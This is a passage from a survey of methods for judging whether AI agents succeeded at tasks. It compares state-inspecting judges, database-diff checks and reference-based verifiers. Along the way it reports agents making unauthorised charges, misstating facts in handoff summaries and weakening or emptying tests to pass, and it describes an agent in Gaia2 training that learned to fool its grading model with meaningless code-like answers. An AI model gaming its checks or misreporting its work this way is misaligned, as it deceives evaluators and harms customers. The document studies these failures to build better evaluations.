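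Because VeriCUA is cautious, it abstained on 18% of runs on AndroidWorld, 22% on OSWorld and 30% on ScienceBoard. The published figures imply that about 42 of the 79 abstentions on OSWorld were successful runs. VeriCUA wrongly declared failure in only about four other successful runs, so almost all the successes it missed there were abstentions. On ScienceBoard, where most runs fail, about 37 of its 50 abstentions were failures, and scoring abstentions as verdicts of failure raised its accuracy.

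VeriCUA's abstentions explain only part of its low false positive rates. If we count only the failed runs on which it gave a verdict, its rates are roughly 9%, 17% and 8% in the three environments, still well below those of the other two judges. This calculation favours VeriCUA somewhat, because the runs on which it abstained were probably harder.

A developer who needs clean examples for training can discard the undecided runs, but a benchmark that counts them as failures would make an agent look worse than it is. VeriCUA also uses about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per phone run, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the script. It also requires keeping the machine, or a snapshot of it, until the judge has finished.

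### Judges that operate the interface

A judge can sometimes see what the system has stored by opening the settings page or the order history, without querying a database. Cui and colleagues' judge, VAGEN, first looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations, then at earlier screenshots. If these don't settle the question, it interacts with the machine by typing commands, running code, or clicking through the interface as the agent did.

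VAGEN was 92.9% accurate on 361 OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured against human-corrected labels. Another judge, built on the same model and given the last 15 screenshots and the agent's actions and responses, was 84.7% accurate. The published precision and recall imply that VAGEN approved about 11% of failed runs and the other judge about 24%.

Cui and colleagues also tested VAGEN without its tools for inspecting the machine. Its accuracy, measured against the benchmark's own scripts, dropped from 83.1% to 78.5% on Claude's runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on runs by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Without the tools, VAGEN was about as accurate as the best judges that read only the recording. Its gain of about five points therefore came from access to the machine, not from the rest of its procedure.

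Most of this gain came from operating the interface. Without it, accuracy on Claude's runs fell to 79.4%, whereas removing only the commands and code lowered it to 82.0%. File and database reads mattered most in VeriCUA, but its interface tools only read the screen that is already open, while VAGEN can navigate to the page that displays the stored value. On AndroidWorld, where VAGEN had no commands, it was still 93.1% accurate on Claude's runs, compared with 87.9% for the best judge that saw only the recording.

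Access to the machine also helps on long runs, because the end state doesn't become harder to read as the agent takes more steps. When Cui and colleagues gave the agent a larger step budget, the judge that read the recording became less accurate, while VAGEN's accuracy stayed about the same.

Using the interface to check the result has risks that reading the file avoids. With the unsaved note, a judge that looks at the open editor sees both lines, just as the agent did. To find out whether the note was saved, the judge has to close it and open it again. If the editor asks whether to save the changes and the judge clicks "Save", the judge completes the task for the agent and destroys the evidence that the agent failed.

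Cui and colleagues recommend running such judges in an isolated environment with limited permissions. In tests that run the judge several times on one machine, they instruct it not to change anything and use a second model call to help enforce this. VeriCUA is stricter, allowing only a fixed list of read operations and comparing the stored data it inspects before and after each check.

### Full access and wrong verdicts

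In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether judges use the access they have. They took finished runs from existing benchmarks, repeated the agents' actions to recreate the end states, and asked the same models to judge the runs with and without access to those states. The runs covered web research, file management, databases and office documents.

Access to the stored state raised the average F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), by about 13 points for both main models. GPT-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. False positive rates changed less consistently than F1 in the areas where the judge could inspect stored files or records.

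| Type of run (number) | GPT-5-mini, no access | GPT-5-mini, access | DeepSeek-V3.2, no access | DeepSeek-V3.2, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files (129) | 42% | 38% | 50% | 49% |
| Databases (100) | 46% | 35% | 70% | 57% |
| Presentations (42) | 14% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Text documents (24) | 39% | 28% | 39% | 28% |
| Spreadsheets (38) | 37% | 9% | 33% | 19% |

On spreadsheets, both judges caught many more failures when they had access to the stored state. On presentations, access didn't reduce false positives, but it helped the judges recognise successes, as stored state had done for VeriCUA. GPT-5-mini's recall on presentations rose from 33% to 71%. On files, DeepSeek approved half of the failed runs even though it could open everything the agent had changed.

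The judges without access may also have seen less than an ordinary transcript contains. In the file-management run that Shi and colleagues print, the record lists the agent's tool calls but not their results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from basic facts that a full log would have included.

Access didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it could inspect the files, although its scores rose on the other two types of task in that test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without access, higher than GPT-5-mini with access.

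By Shi and colleagues' classification, most of the errors that DeepSeek still made with access came from misusing evidence it had. On file tasks, about 56% of the errors were misreadings of what a tool returned, 37% were faulty conclusions from correct evidence, and 7% came from missing or wrong tool calls. On databases, the figures were roughly 49%, 42% and 9%.

The published cases make that conclusion less certain. In one, an agent asked to fix a bug in a computer-vision program made a change that didn't address it. The judge read the whole file but didn't recognise the real bug. Shi and colleagues class this as a misread output, but also say the judge lacked the necessary knowledge.

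In another case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into one folder, and the agent left one copy of each where it was. The judge found this, noticed that the instruction could be read either way, and accepted the agent's reading. The official checker required every copy to move. In both cases, the judge saw the complete end state but lacked a clear standard for what it should be.

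### A judge that reads database differences

A benchmark can compute the state difference and give it to the judge instead of letting the judge explore. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use images to carry out tasks in simulated apps, for example filling a shopping cart from product photos. Each task specifies which records the agent should create, change or delete. A program compares these with the actual changes and computes an F1 score, where precision is the share of actual changes that match the specification and recall is the share of specified changes that occurred.

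The score gives partial credit. Suppose the specification for order 1047 requires one new refund record with ten fields, and the agent refunds the customer $45 instead of $54 but gets the other nine fields right. The record still scores 0.9. If the agent creates the correct refund twice, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Any change to a table that should have stayed the same reduces the score to zero.

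A language model also judges each run. It receives the conversation, the tool calls and results, the images, the completion criteria and the database differences. It is allowed to trust what the environment returned, but not what the agent claims. The agent passes only if it completed the task, followed the details of the instructions, used tools validly, caused no side effects and reported accurate information.

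Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 runs and compared four judges with the majority verdict.

| Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Failed runs approved | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 3.6% | 40.9% |

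Claude, the benchmark's default judge, approved 2 of the 56 failed runs. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, so Claude came fairly close to the level of a human annotator. But Qwen approved 10 of the same 56, so the database differences alone don't explain Claude's low rate.

The experts received the same database differences and criteria as the judges, which makes the comparison fair and suggests that most of the remaining disagreements concern how to interpret the evidence. If the differences omitted an effect, it would be missing for both the experts and the judges. Ma and colleagues report these figures only for judges that had the differences, so the figures don't show how much worse the judges would do without them.

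The two measures often disagree. Among runs with an F1 score of at least 0.8, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In most of these failed runs, the agent performed the main action but got a detail wrong, misread an image or changed something it shouldn't have. Many such errors are visible in the stored records, but a run with a single wrong field can still get a high F1 score. Others, such as a wrong price in a message to the user, may not appear in the database.

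## When is a check of the final state itself wrong?

A check of the final state can miss an error, such as a wrong price in a message. It can also reject a good run or pass an agent that did nothing. These mistakes distort benchmark scores, and they also distort the many studies of judges that treat the check's result as the truth.

Checks of the final state are popular for good reasons, though a matching database doesn't always mean that the agent handled the task properly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench's database comparison because it leaves no room for subjective judgment. The comparison also works as intended. In a test from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the official scoring program gave full marks to a recorded passing run and zero to the same run with one corrupted database write.

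### The right database, reached the wrong way

In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to upgrade a basic-economy ticket. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, quoted an extra $69 without looking up any fares, and the customer agreed to pay it from a gift card. The upgrade cost $209, which the agent charged without asking again and mentioned only afterwards. The final database matched the reference, so the run earned the full reward.

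Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs "corrupt successes". They ran three agents four times on each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-5 then judged the runs, with access to the company's policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript. A run counted as clean only if the benchmark passed it and the judge answered yes to all six of these questions:

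- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about its own actions match its tool calls?
- Did it report the data from its tools correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions, or explain why it couldn't?

| Agent | Domain | Passed by the benchmark | Passed with no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
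|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on the benchmark's own score but falls behind it once violations count.

The 27% to 78% range covers faults of very different severity. One wrong statement about baggage rules disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does, so these figures don't show how often a customer would have been harmed.

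They also depend on GPT-5's judgment, which Cao and colleagues checked in three ways. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings. Where the judge had found an unnecessary or forbidden call, a program checked whether the agent had made any calls missing from the task's reference actions, and it had in about 90% of cases. This is weaker confirmation, because a call can be missing from the reference and still be allowed. The researchers also read all 131 airline runs that the benchmark had passed and the judge had flagged, and confirmed 124. In a few of these, the simulated customer had ended the conversation before the agent could do what it had promised.

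All three checks cover only violations that the judge reported, so they measure its false alarms but not its misses. If GPT-5 missed violations, the true shares are higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and came out best. It may well have been the most careful agent, but nobody reviewed the runs it cleared, so the checks can't rule out that it was lenient towards itself.

In a smaller test, the checking tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect reward. Some of these violations, such as doing a calculation without the required tool, may have caused no damage.

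An agent can also reach the right result by using information about the answer that it came across during the run. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) points out that a benchmark can verify an outcome without establishing whether that outcome depended on such information.

### When nothing should change

Suppose again that the customer asks for the refund on order 1047 on day 45, when the shop's policy forbids it. The correct final database contains no refund, so an agent that explains the policy and refuses will pass. An agent that crashes before its first message will also pass, as will one that writes "I've refunded $54 to your card" without calling the refund tool. Advani looked for false successes only among failed runs, so those counts wouldn't include a false claim like this.

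Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. A later replay in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that an empty response is enough for slightly fewer retail tasks, 5 of 115, because these require neither a database change nor any particular information in the reply.

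We can't correct for this by subtracting 38 points from every agent's score, because a competent agent passes the same tasks by correctly refusing, and the database can't be used to distinguish it from the empty agent.

Real agents also pass such tasks by accident. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, a customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opened three of his five reservations, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one he meant, and transferred him to a human with the wrong booking number. The run passed because the correct outcome was to leave the flight booked. A judge that read the log could have caught the mistake, because the tool output showed the route.

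In another run, a customer wanted business class for three passengers and would pay at most $1,000 extra. Mistral presented the fare for one passenger as the total for all three, which made the upgrade look affordable. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message. The run passed because the agent never got the chance to make the upgrade, which would have been wrong.

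Coding benchmarks have a similar problem if the project's existing tests already pass. *TensorBench* (2026) counts a run as a success if the test suite passes after the agent's changes, and has no independent hidden tests. Two models therefore examined all 1,393 runs for empty patches, weakened tests and new tests that would pass whatever the code did. Based on their findings, the paper treats the pass rates of Qwen3 (22.1%) and Gemini 3.1 (31.7%) as loose upper bounds on the share of tasks completed.

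Zhu and colleagues recommend target states complex enough that a trivial change can't produce them. That doesn't help when a refund is forbidden, because the right outcome is no change. For such tasks, the judge needs the transcript, which shows whether the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it couldn't refund it.

### Only one accepted form of success

Checks can also be too strict. In one web task from Lù and colleagues' collection, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The benchmark failed the run because its rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

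Across the collection, the benchmarks' rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts had labelled successful. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate was 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's was 33.3% by the experts' labels, but 25.6% and 29.5% by the rules. The rules therefore lowered both agents' scores and reversed their ranking.

The national park rule compares text, but checks of stored state make similar mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures.

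| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Failures reviewed | Valid solutions rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its apps | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers, against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

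By the reviewers' labels, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one broken OSWorld task, the agent had to get the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The review covered only runs the checkers had failed, so it doesn't measure how often they pass bad runs.

The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, so the repairs don't seem to have removed every error. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the original benchmark's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the checkers relied on details of live websites that had since changed. These faults lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

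Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, where agents attack web applications and the checkers were too lenient. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The checker looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, but the command can appear there without running. This error had inflated the agents' measured performance by 32.5%. Agents could also pass the check for another type of attack by contacting a certain server directly instead of making the target application do it. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

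### Harm outside the checked state

Suppose an agent correctly refunds $54 for order 1047 and then, without being asked, orders a second kettle on the customer's card. A script that checks only for the refund will pass this run. For this reason, Lù and colleagues had experts label side effects separately from success. The experts flag an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, whether or not it completed the task.

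τ-bench compares the whole database and would catch the extra order. But a whole-database comparison also rejects legitimate changes that the task's author didn't foresee. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel, change or insure a basic-economy ticket, then offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allows. The customer accepted. Had the agent made the booking, the database would have differed from the reference and the run would have failed. It passed only because the conversation ended first.

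A narrow check therefore misses harm, but widening it can fail runs that did the task well. Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every end state that a successful run could reach, while also checking the parts of the system that the task shouldn't affect. The task's author would then have to list the required, allowed and forbidden changes, which takes more work than recording one correct database.

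An agent can cause harm without changing the database. In another of Cao and colleagues' runs, a customer demanding compensation falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required, so the run passed. A colleague who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

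Judges that see the agent's actions could in principle catch unrequested purchases and false summaries, but those that Lù and colleagues tested were very poor at detecting side effects. The published rates imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects. GPT-4o flagged about 860 runs, including 66 of the 72. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised far fewer false alarms but found fewer than half of the 72. The question put to the judges may partly explain these results, because it covered unnecessary actions that "could lead to" side effects, which describes a lot of clumsy but harmless behaviour.

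### What do the "true" labels rest on?

In studies of judges, the labels come from annotators, who often see only a recording, or from official checkers, which check only the values they query. Both kinds of label favour judges that rely on the same evidence.

In an invented set of 100 runs, 50 succeeded. Ten of the failures look like successes on the screen, but the agent didn't save its work. Five of the successes take a valid form that the official checker doesn't accept. One judge passes every run that looks successful in the screenshots, and another inspects the machine and judges every run correctly.

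| Source of the labels | Runs labelled successful | Accuracy of the screenshot judge | Accuracy of the state judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who watch recordings | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Official checker | 45 | 85% | 95% |
| What really happened | 50 | 90% | 100% |

The screenshot judge looks better when scored against the annotators' labels, and the state judge when scored against the checker's. Both sets of labels count some of the state judge's correct verdicts as errors. A script that copied the official checker's query would score 100% on the checker's labels, even though it would fail five good runs.

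Dong and colleagues showed how much verdicts can depend on the evidence provided. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet reviewed all 150 runs with the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. When the researchers removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5's count of valid solutions that the checkers had rejected fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's fell from 10 to 6. A text-only review would therefore have made the checkers look more accurate than a review that included screenshots.

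The human reviewers also worked from screenshots, and the results might have changed again if they had had access to the machine. When OSWorld's checker failed a run that looked right to them, the run may have been a valid solution, or they may have overlooked an unsaved change. Some of the eight OSWorld solutions in the table could therefore be real failures. The two groups of human reviewers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.59), although the 104 runs they reviewed included every run on which the models had disagreed.

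The same doubt applies to some of Lù and colleagues' results. On WorkArena, the rules passed 91.9% of the runs the experts considered successful and none that they considered failures. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software, the rules passed only 38.5% of the runs the experts considered successful. The rules may have been too strict, or the experts may have missed failures that the screen didn't show. For example, an unsaved change can look complete, so an expert may see no reason to check the environment.

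This affects how we should read the earlier comparisons. Under Wang and colleagues' labels for phone runs, a judge could be marked wrong for correctly detecting a silent failure. Sun and colleagues used official checkers, which favour judges that query stored state, but their audit of VeriCUA's false positives showed that the checkers' errors can also count against such a judge. Cui and colleagues' judge was 83.1% accurate on Claude's runs when measured against the benchmark's own scripts, and 92.9% against labels that people had corrected. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the gap of almost ten points is larger than most differences between judges.

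Researchers can reduce the bias by preserving the machine after each run and having annotators inspect it every time, even when the screenshots look conclusive. This is expensive, so they often recheck only the runs where their judge disagrees with the checker's official label. Correcting only those labels can raise the judge's score but never lower it, because errors that the judge and the checker share are never found. Rechecking a random sample of the runs where they agree, both passes and failures, would help find those errors.

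Researchers can also build runs whose outcome they already know. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* replayed a correct run with one write corrupted, and Mohammadi inserted faults in a similar way. Dong and colleagues recommend testing checkers on valid alternatives as well as on violations. The labels for such runs don't depend on what an annotator could see or what a script queried, but the runs cover only the faults and alternative solutions that the researchers thought of.

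The environment must also record what a correct agent does. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated health records, doesn't save the new entries agents submit. The agent receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", though no code writes the entry. The benchmark's own paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. A judge that queried the records after a perfect run would find no entry and fail the agent. Running a known correct solution first, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem before anyone used the stored records as labels.

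## What does a reference solution or hidden specification add?

A known correct solution can reveal a broken environment. It also lets a judge compare the agent's run with it instead of working out what the task required. In published tests, a reference helps most when a task has one right result, but it can make a judge worse when many results are acceptable.

### What each kind of reference fixes

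Task authors can write down the correct result in several forms. Suppose the shop's policy allows the $54 refund on order 1047.

| Material | What it fixes | For order 1047 | A valid solution it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference actions | The calls a correct run makes, and sometimes their order | One refund call for $54 to the original card | The agent refunds $45 by mistake, then adds the missing $9 |
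| Expected end state | The records that exist after the run | One refund record of $54 | The same two refunds, because they leave two records |
| Answer key | What the agent tells the user | "$54" | "Fifty-four dollars", if a program compares the text |
| Hidden tests | What certain queries or programs return | The refunds for this order add up to $54 | A refund through a newer payment system, if the test queries only the old one |
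| Private rubric | A list of requirements in words | The agent refunds $54 and gives an arrival date | A correct refund without a date, if the customer never asked for one |

The same reference solution can make grading strict or lenient, depending on how a program uses it. τ-bench uses its reference actions only to compute the expected database, so an agent that reaches that database through different calls still passes. A program that compared the calls themselves would fail that agent.

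Coding tasks often use hidden tests, which run the agent's code and pass any version that behaves correctly. But these tests can fail good work if they depend on something the agent couldn't have known. For example, if a hidden test calls a function named `issue_refund` and the task description doesn't include that name, correct code with a different function name will fail.

### How the ARE verifier matches actions

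*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025), a platform for building simulated environments, includes a verifier that compares an agent's actions with reference actions. Its benchmark, Gaia2, runs on a simulated phone with apps for email, chat, calendars and taxis. For each task, an annotator records the smallest set of "write" actions (those that change something) needed to solve it. The verifier ignores searches and other read actions, because many different searches can lead to the same correct result.

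Suppose a user asks an agent to message Ana and Ben about dinner, wait three minutes, and then order a cab. The verifier would check the run as follows:

1. A program counts how often the agent used each write tool. If the counts differ from those in the reference, the run fails.
2. The program sorts the reference actions so that each one comes after the actions it depends on. Here, the cab comes after both messages.
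3. For each reference action, the program looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and doesn't already have a match.
4. It compares exactly those values that must be identical, such as the ID of an email that the agent replies to.
5. For flexible values, such as the text of a message, a language model sees the user's task and both versions, and decides whether they are equivalent. It has guidelines for each tool.
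6. The program checks the order. The agent can message Ana and Ben in either order, but it must order the cab after both.
7. It checks the timing. For a delay of three minutes, the cab order can come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The run passes only if every reference action finds a match. In tasks with several rounds of conversation, the verifier checks each round separately.

This procedure can distinguish runs that end in the same state. If an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, the final calendar is right, but the extra write action makes the run fail. *ARE* presents this control as an advantage, such as for safety, though a user who cares only about the final calendar might consider the run a success.

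The verifier also never treats two different write actions as equivalent. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails even if the recipient gets the same text. The benchmark's designers try to prevent this by writing tasks with only one correct set of write actions.

### Access or structure?

The researchers tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled, and compared it with a judge that made the whole decision in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

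| Judge | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 72% | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | 98% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that about 140 of the runs succeeded. The single-prompt judge approved about a third of the failed runs, while the ARE verifier approved only one or two of them.

The weaker judge also had privileged material, so the reference may not explain why it did worse. The judge's prompt contained all the agent's actions and the criteria, including the order constraints, the required timing, and the exact and flexible checks. Those criteria make sense only in relation to the reference actions, so the judge probably had most of the information that the verifier used.

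The main difference was therefore how the two judges made the comparison. In the ARE verifier, a program counts the actions, pairs them up, and checks identifiers, order and times. The language model only answers small questions, such as whether two emails are equivalent. In the other judge, the model had to do all of this at once. Most of its false approvals probably occurred because it failed to use evidence in the prompt. The same may be true of Advani's judges, which improved little when they received the list of expected actions.

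With the more structured method, the choice of model made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both reached 0.98 precision and 0.89 recall with prompts that the researchers had tuned for Llama.

The precision of 0.99 shows that the verifier applies its standard reliably, but not how often that standard rejects work a user would accept. People labelled each run with the verdict the verifier was supposed to return. If they followed its rule about equivalent actions, they marked a message sent through the wrong app as a failure, and the verifier's rejection counted as correct.

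Even with a reference, an agent can exploit the part of the decision that a model still makes. Gaia2's search tasks need only one write action, the agent's answer to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the model judges that answer equivalent to the reference. In early training experiments, an agent learned to fill its answer with increasingly complex code-like text. The answer contained no useful information, but the model approved it despite having the correct answer for comparison. Adding a separate check of the message's style stopped the exploit.

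### When a correct reference misleads

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well a judge finds errors when it sees a correct reference, the source material, both or neither. The judge checked news summaries and answers to questions that have a single correct answer. For the summaries, the source was the article and the reference was a summary written by a person. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct items not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5.

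| What the judge saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. This is partly because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

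On the summaries, adding a correct reference undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had the article alone and 70% when it also had the reference summary. A good summary can include a fact that another good summary leaves out, and the judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors even when it could have found them in the article.

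The summary result comes from one judge and one collection of articles, though it held up in two repeated runs. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. Neither test used agent runs. If the result carries over to agents, a reference should help a judge grade a refund amount, which has one right value, but could lead it to reject good alternatives when grading a travel plan or a code change.

Telling a judge the requirements may be safer than showing it one solution that meets them. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied the judge's inputs on 166 answers that a model had written from retrieved passages. Showing the judge those passages raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Telling it what counted as an error reduced false accusations the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer.

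A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted the errors in 624 verdicts based on reference answers. Five accepted a wrong answer, while 66 rejected a correct one, mostly because the references were incomplete. The paper concludes that a grader can trust a match with the reference, but needs independent facts if the reference doesn't settle the question. The "Acadia National Park" rule also erred by rejecting correct answers.

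### When the reference is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges questions from four existing collections, but deliberately replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or someone with no connection to football. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it followed the false reference.

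The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a collection of science questions where most judges did particularly badly. The first figure in each cell is for the original reference and the second for the false one.

| Judge | Unrelated false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
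| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, because half the answers contradict the reference. Llama's 36.2% is lower, so it must have accepted at least a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference. It appears to have graded many of them from memory. When the false references matched what the judge already believed, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

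Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges are vulnerable and that changing the prompt doesn't solve the problem. But their figures suggest that newer reasoning models are much less affected. GPT-5 lost at most three percentage points on any of the four collections.

A judge can be right to ignore a false reference. If a benchmark's answer key contains a mistake, a judge that relies on its own knowledge may reach the right verdict, although this experiment would count that verdict as an error. Relying on its own knowledge does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. For order 1047, the judge has no memory of the amount. If the reference mistakenly listed $45, a judge that followed it would reject the correct refund, and it could catch the mistake only by checking the order record.

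### Human judgments as a reference

For some tasks, no single answer can serve as the reference because the standard depends on what people find acceptable. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that read a user's emails, calendar and notes, then write a message or post. The message should include what the task needs and leave out private details that the recipient shouldn't see. A judge can read everything the agent sent, so the difficulty is deciding which of the disclosed details were inappropriate.

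The researchers paid people to mark whether each of two sample responses to a task leaked private information or omitted something relevant, and to explain why. They then gave four judges different amounts of this material and compared the verdicts with labels they had carefully assigned themselves. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa.

| What the judge saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
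| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge, only the annotators' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Agreement rose with each addition, but the test covers only 30 tasks (60 responses), so a single kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. Not every judge improved, since GPT-5.5's agreement on leaks rose from 0.59 to 0.67 when it saw the other response's annotations, then fell back to 0.59 when it saw both sets.

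With both sets, the judge saw people's labels for the response it was judging. Copying the majority label would have scored 0.62 on leaks, slightly better than the judges did. A judge scoring a new response won't have labels for it, so Tamber and colleagues treat the middle condition as more representative of normal use. In that condition, the average gain was 0.09 on leaks and 0.08 on omissions, and two of the four judges got slightly worse on omissions.

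The annotators had limited evidence too. They saw the two responses but not the agent's tool calls or the stored notes, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained the missing detail. If both responses left out the same fact, the annotations would probably not help a judge notice it.

The annotations also made the judges agree more with each other on new responses. Their average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. However, judges that follow the same annotations can also share the same mistakes.

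The researchers also used small models as judges to train agents. Training made agents worse when the judge lacked the annotations, but when the judge had them, one agent's share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. The judges that measured this improvement also had human annotations, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the training method.

### Can a judge write its own standard?

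If no reference exists, a judge can solve the task first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improves verdicts when the judge's answer is right and worsens them when it is wrong, because the judge then penalises correct answers that differ from its own.

A judge may also come up with its own reference answer without being told to. Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 20% of correct answers as false when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

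Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had the judge write down what success would look like instead of producing an answer. They designed the method to reduce "agreement bias", which they define as a tendency to over-validate an agent's behaviour by judging flawed runs as consistent with the task. They measure the direction of a judge's errors as

bias = (1/n) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ*)

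Here r̂ᵢ is the judge's verdict on run i and rᵢ* is the correct verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a judge reviews 100 runs, approving 12 failed ones and rejecting 4 successful ones, its bias is (12 − 4)/100, or 0.08. A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because its false approvals and false rejections can cancel out.

Their method, self-grounded verification, has two steps:

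1. The model sees the task and the first screenshot, and describes how a successful run would look. It hasn't seen what the agent did.
2. The same model sees the task, its own description, and the full run of screenshots and actions. It then gives a verdict.

The description in step 1 can't justify the agent's choices, because the model hasn't been shown them yet. For the same reason, Rosset and colleagues write their verifier's rubric before showing the run to any model.

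The researchers tested the method on about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks with images. The table shows five of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Failed runs approved, one step | Failed runs approved, two steps | Recall, one step | Recall, two steps |
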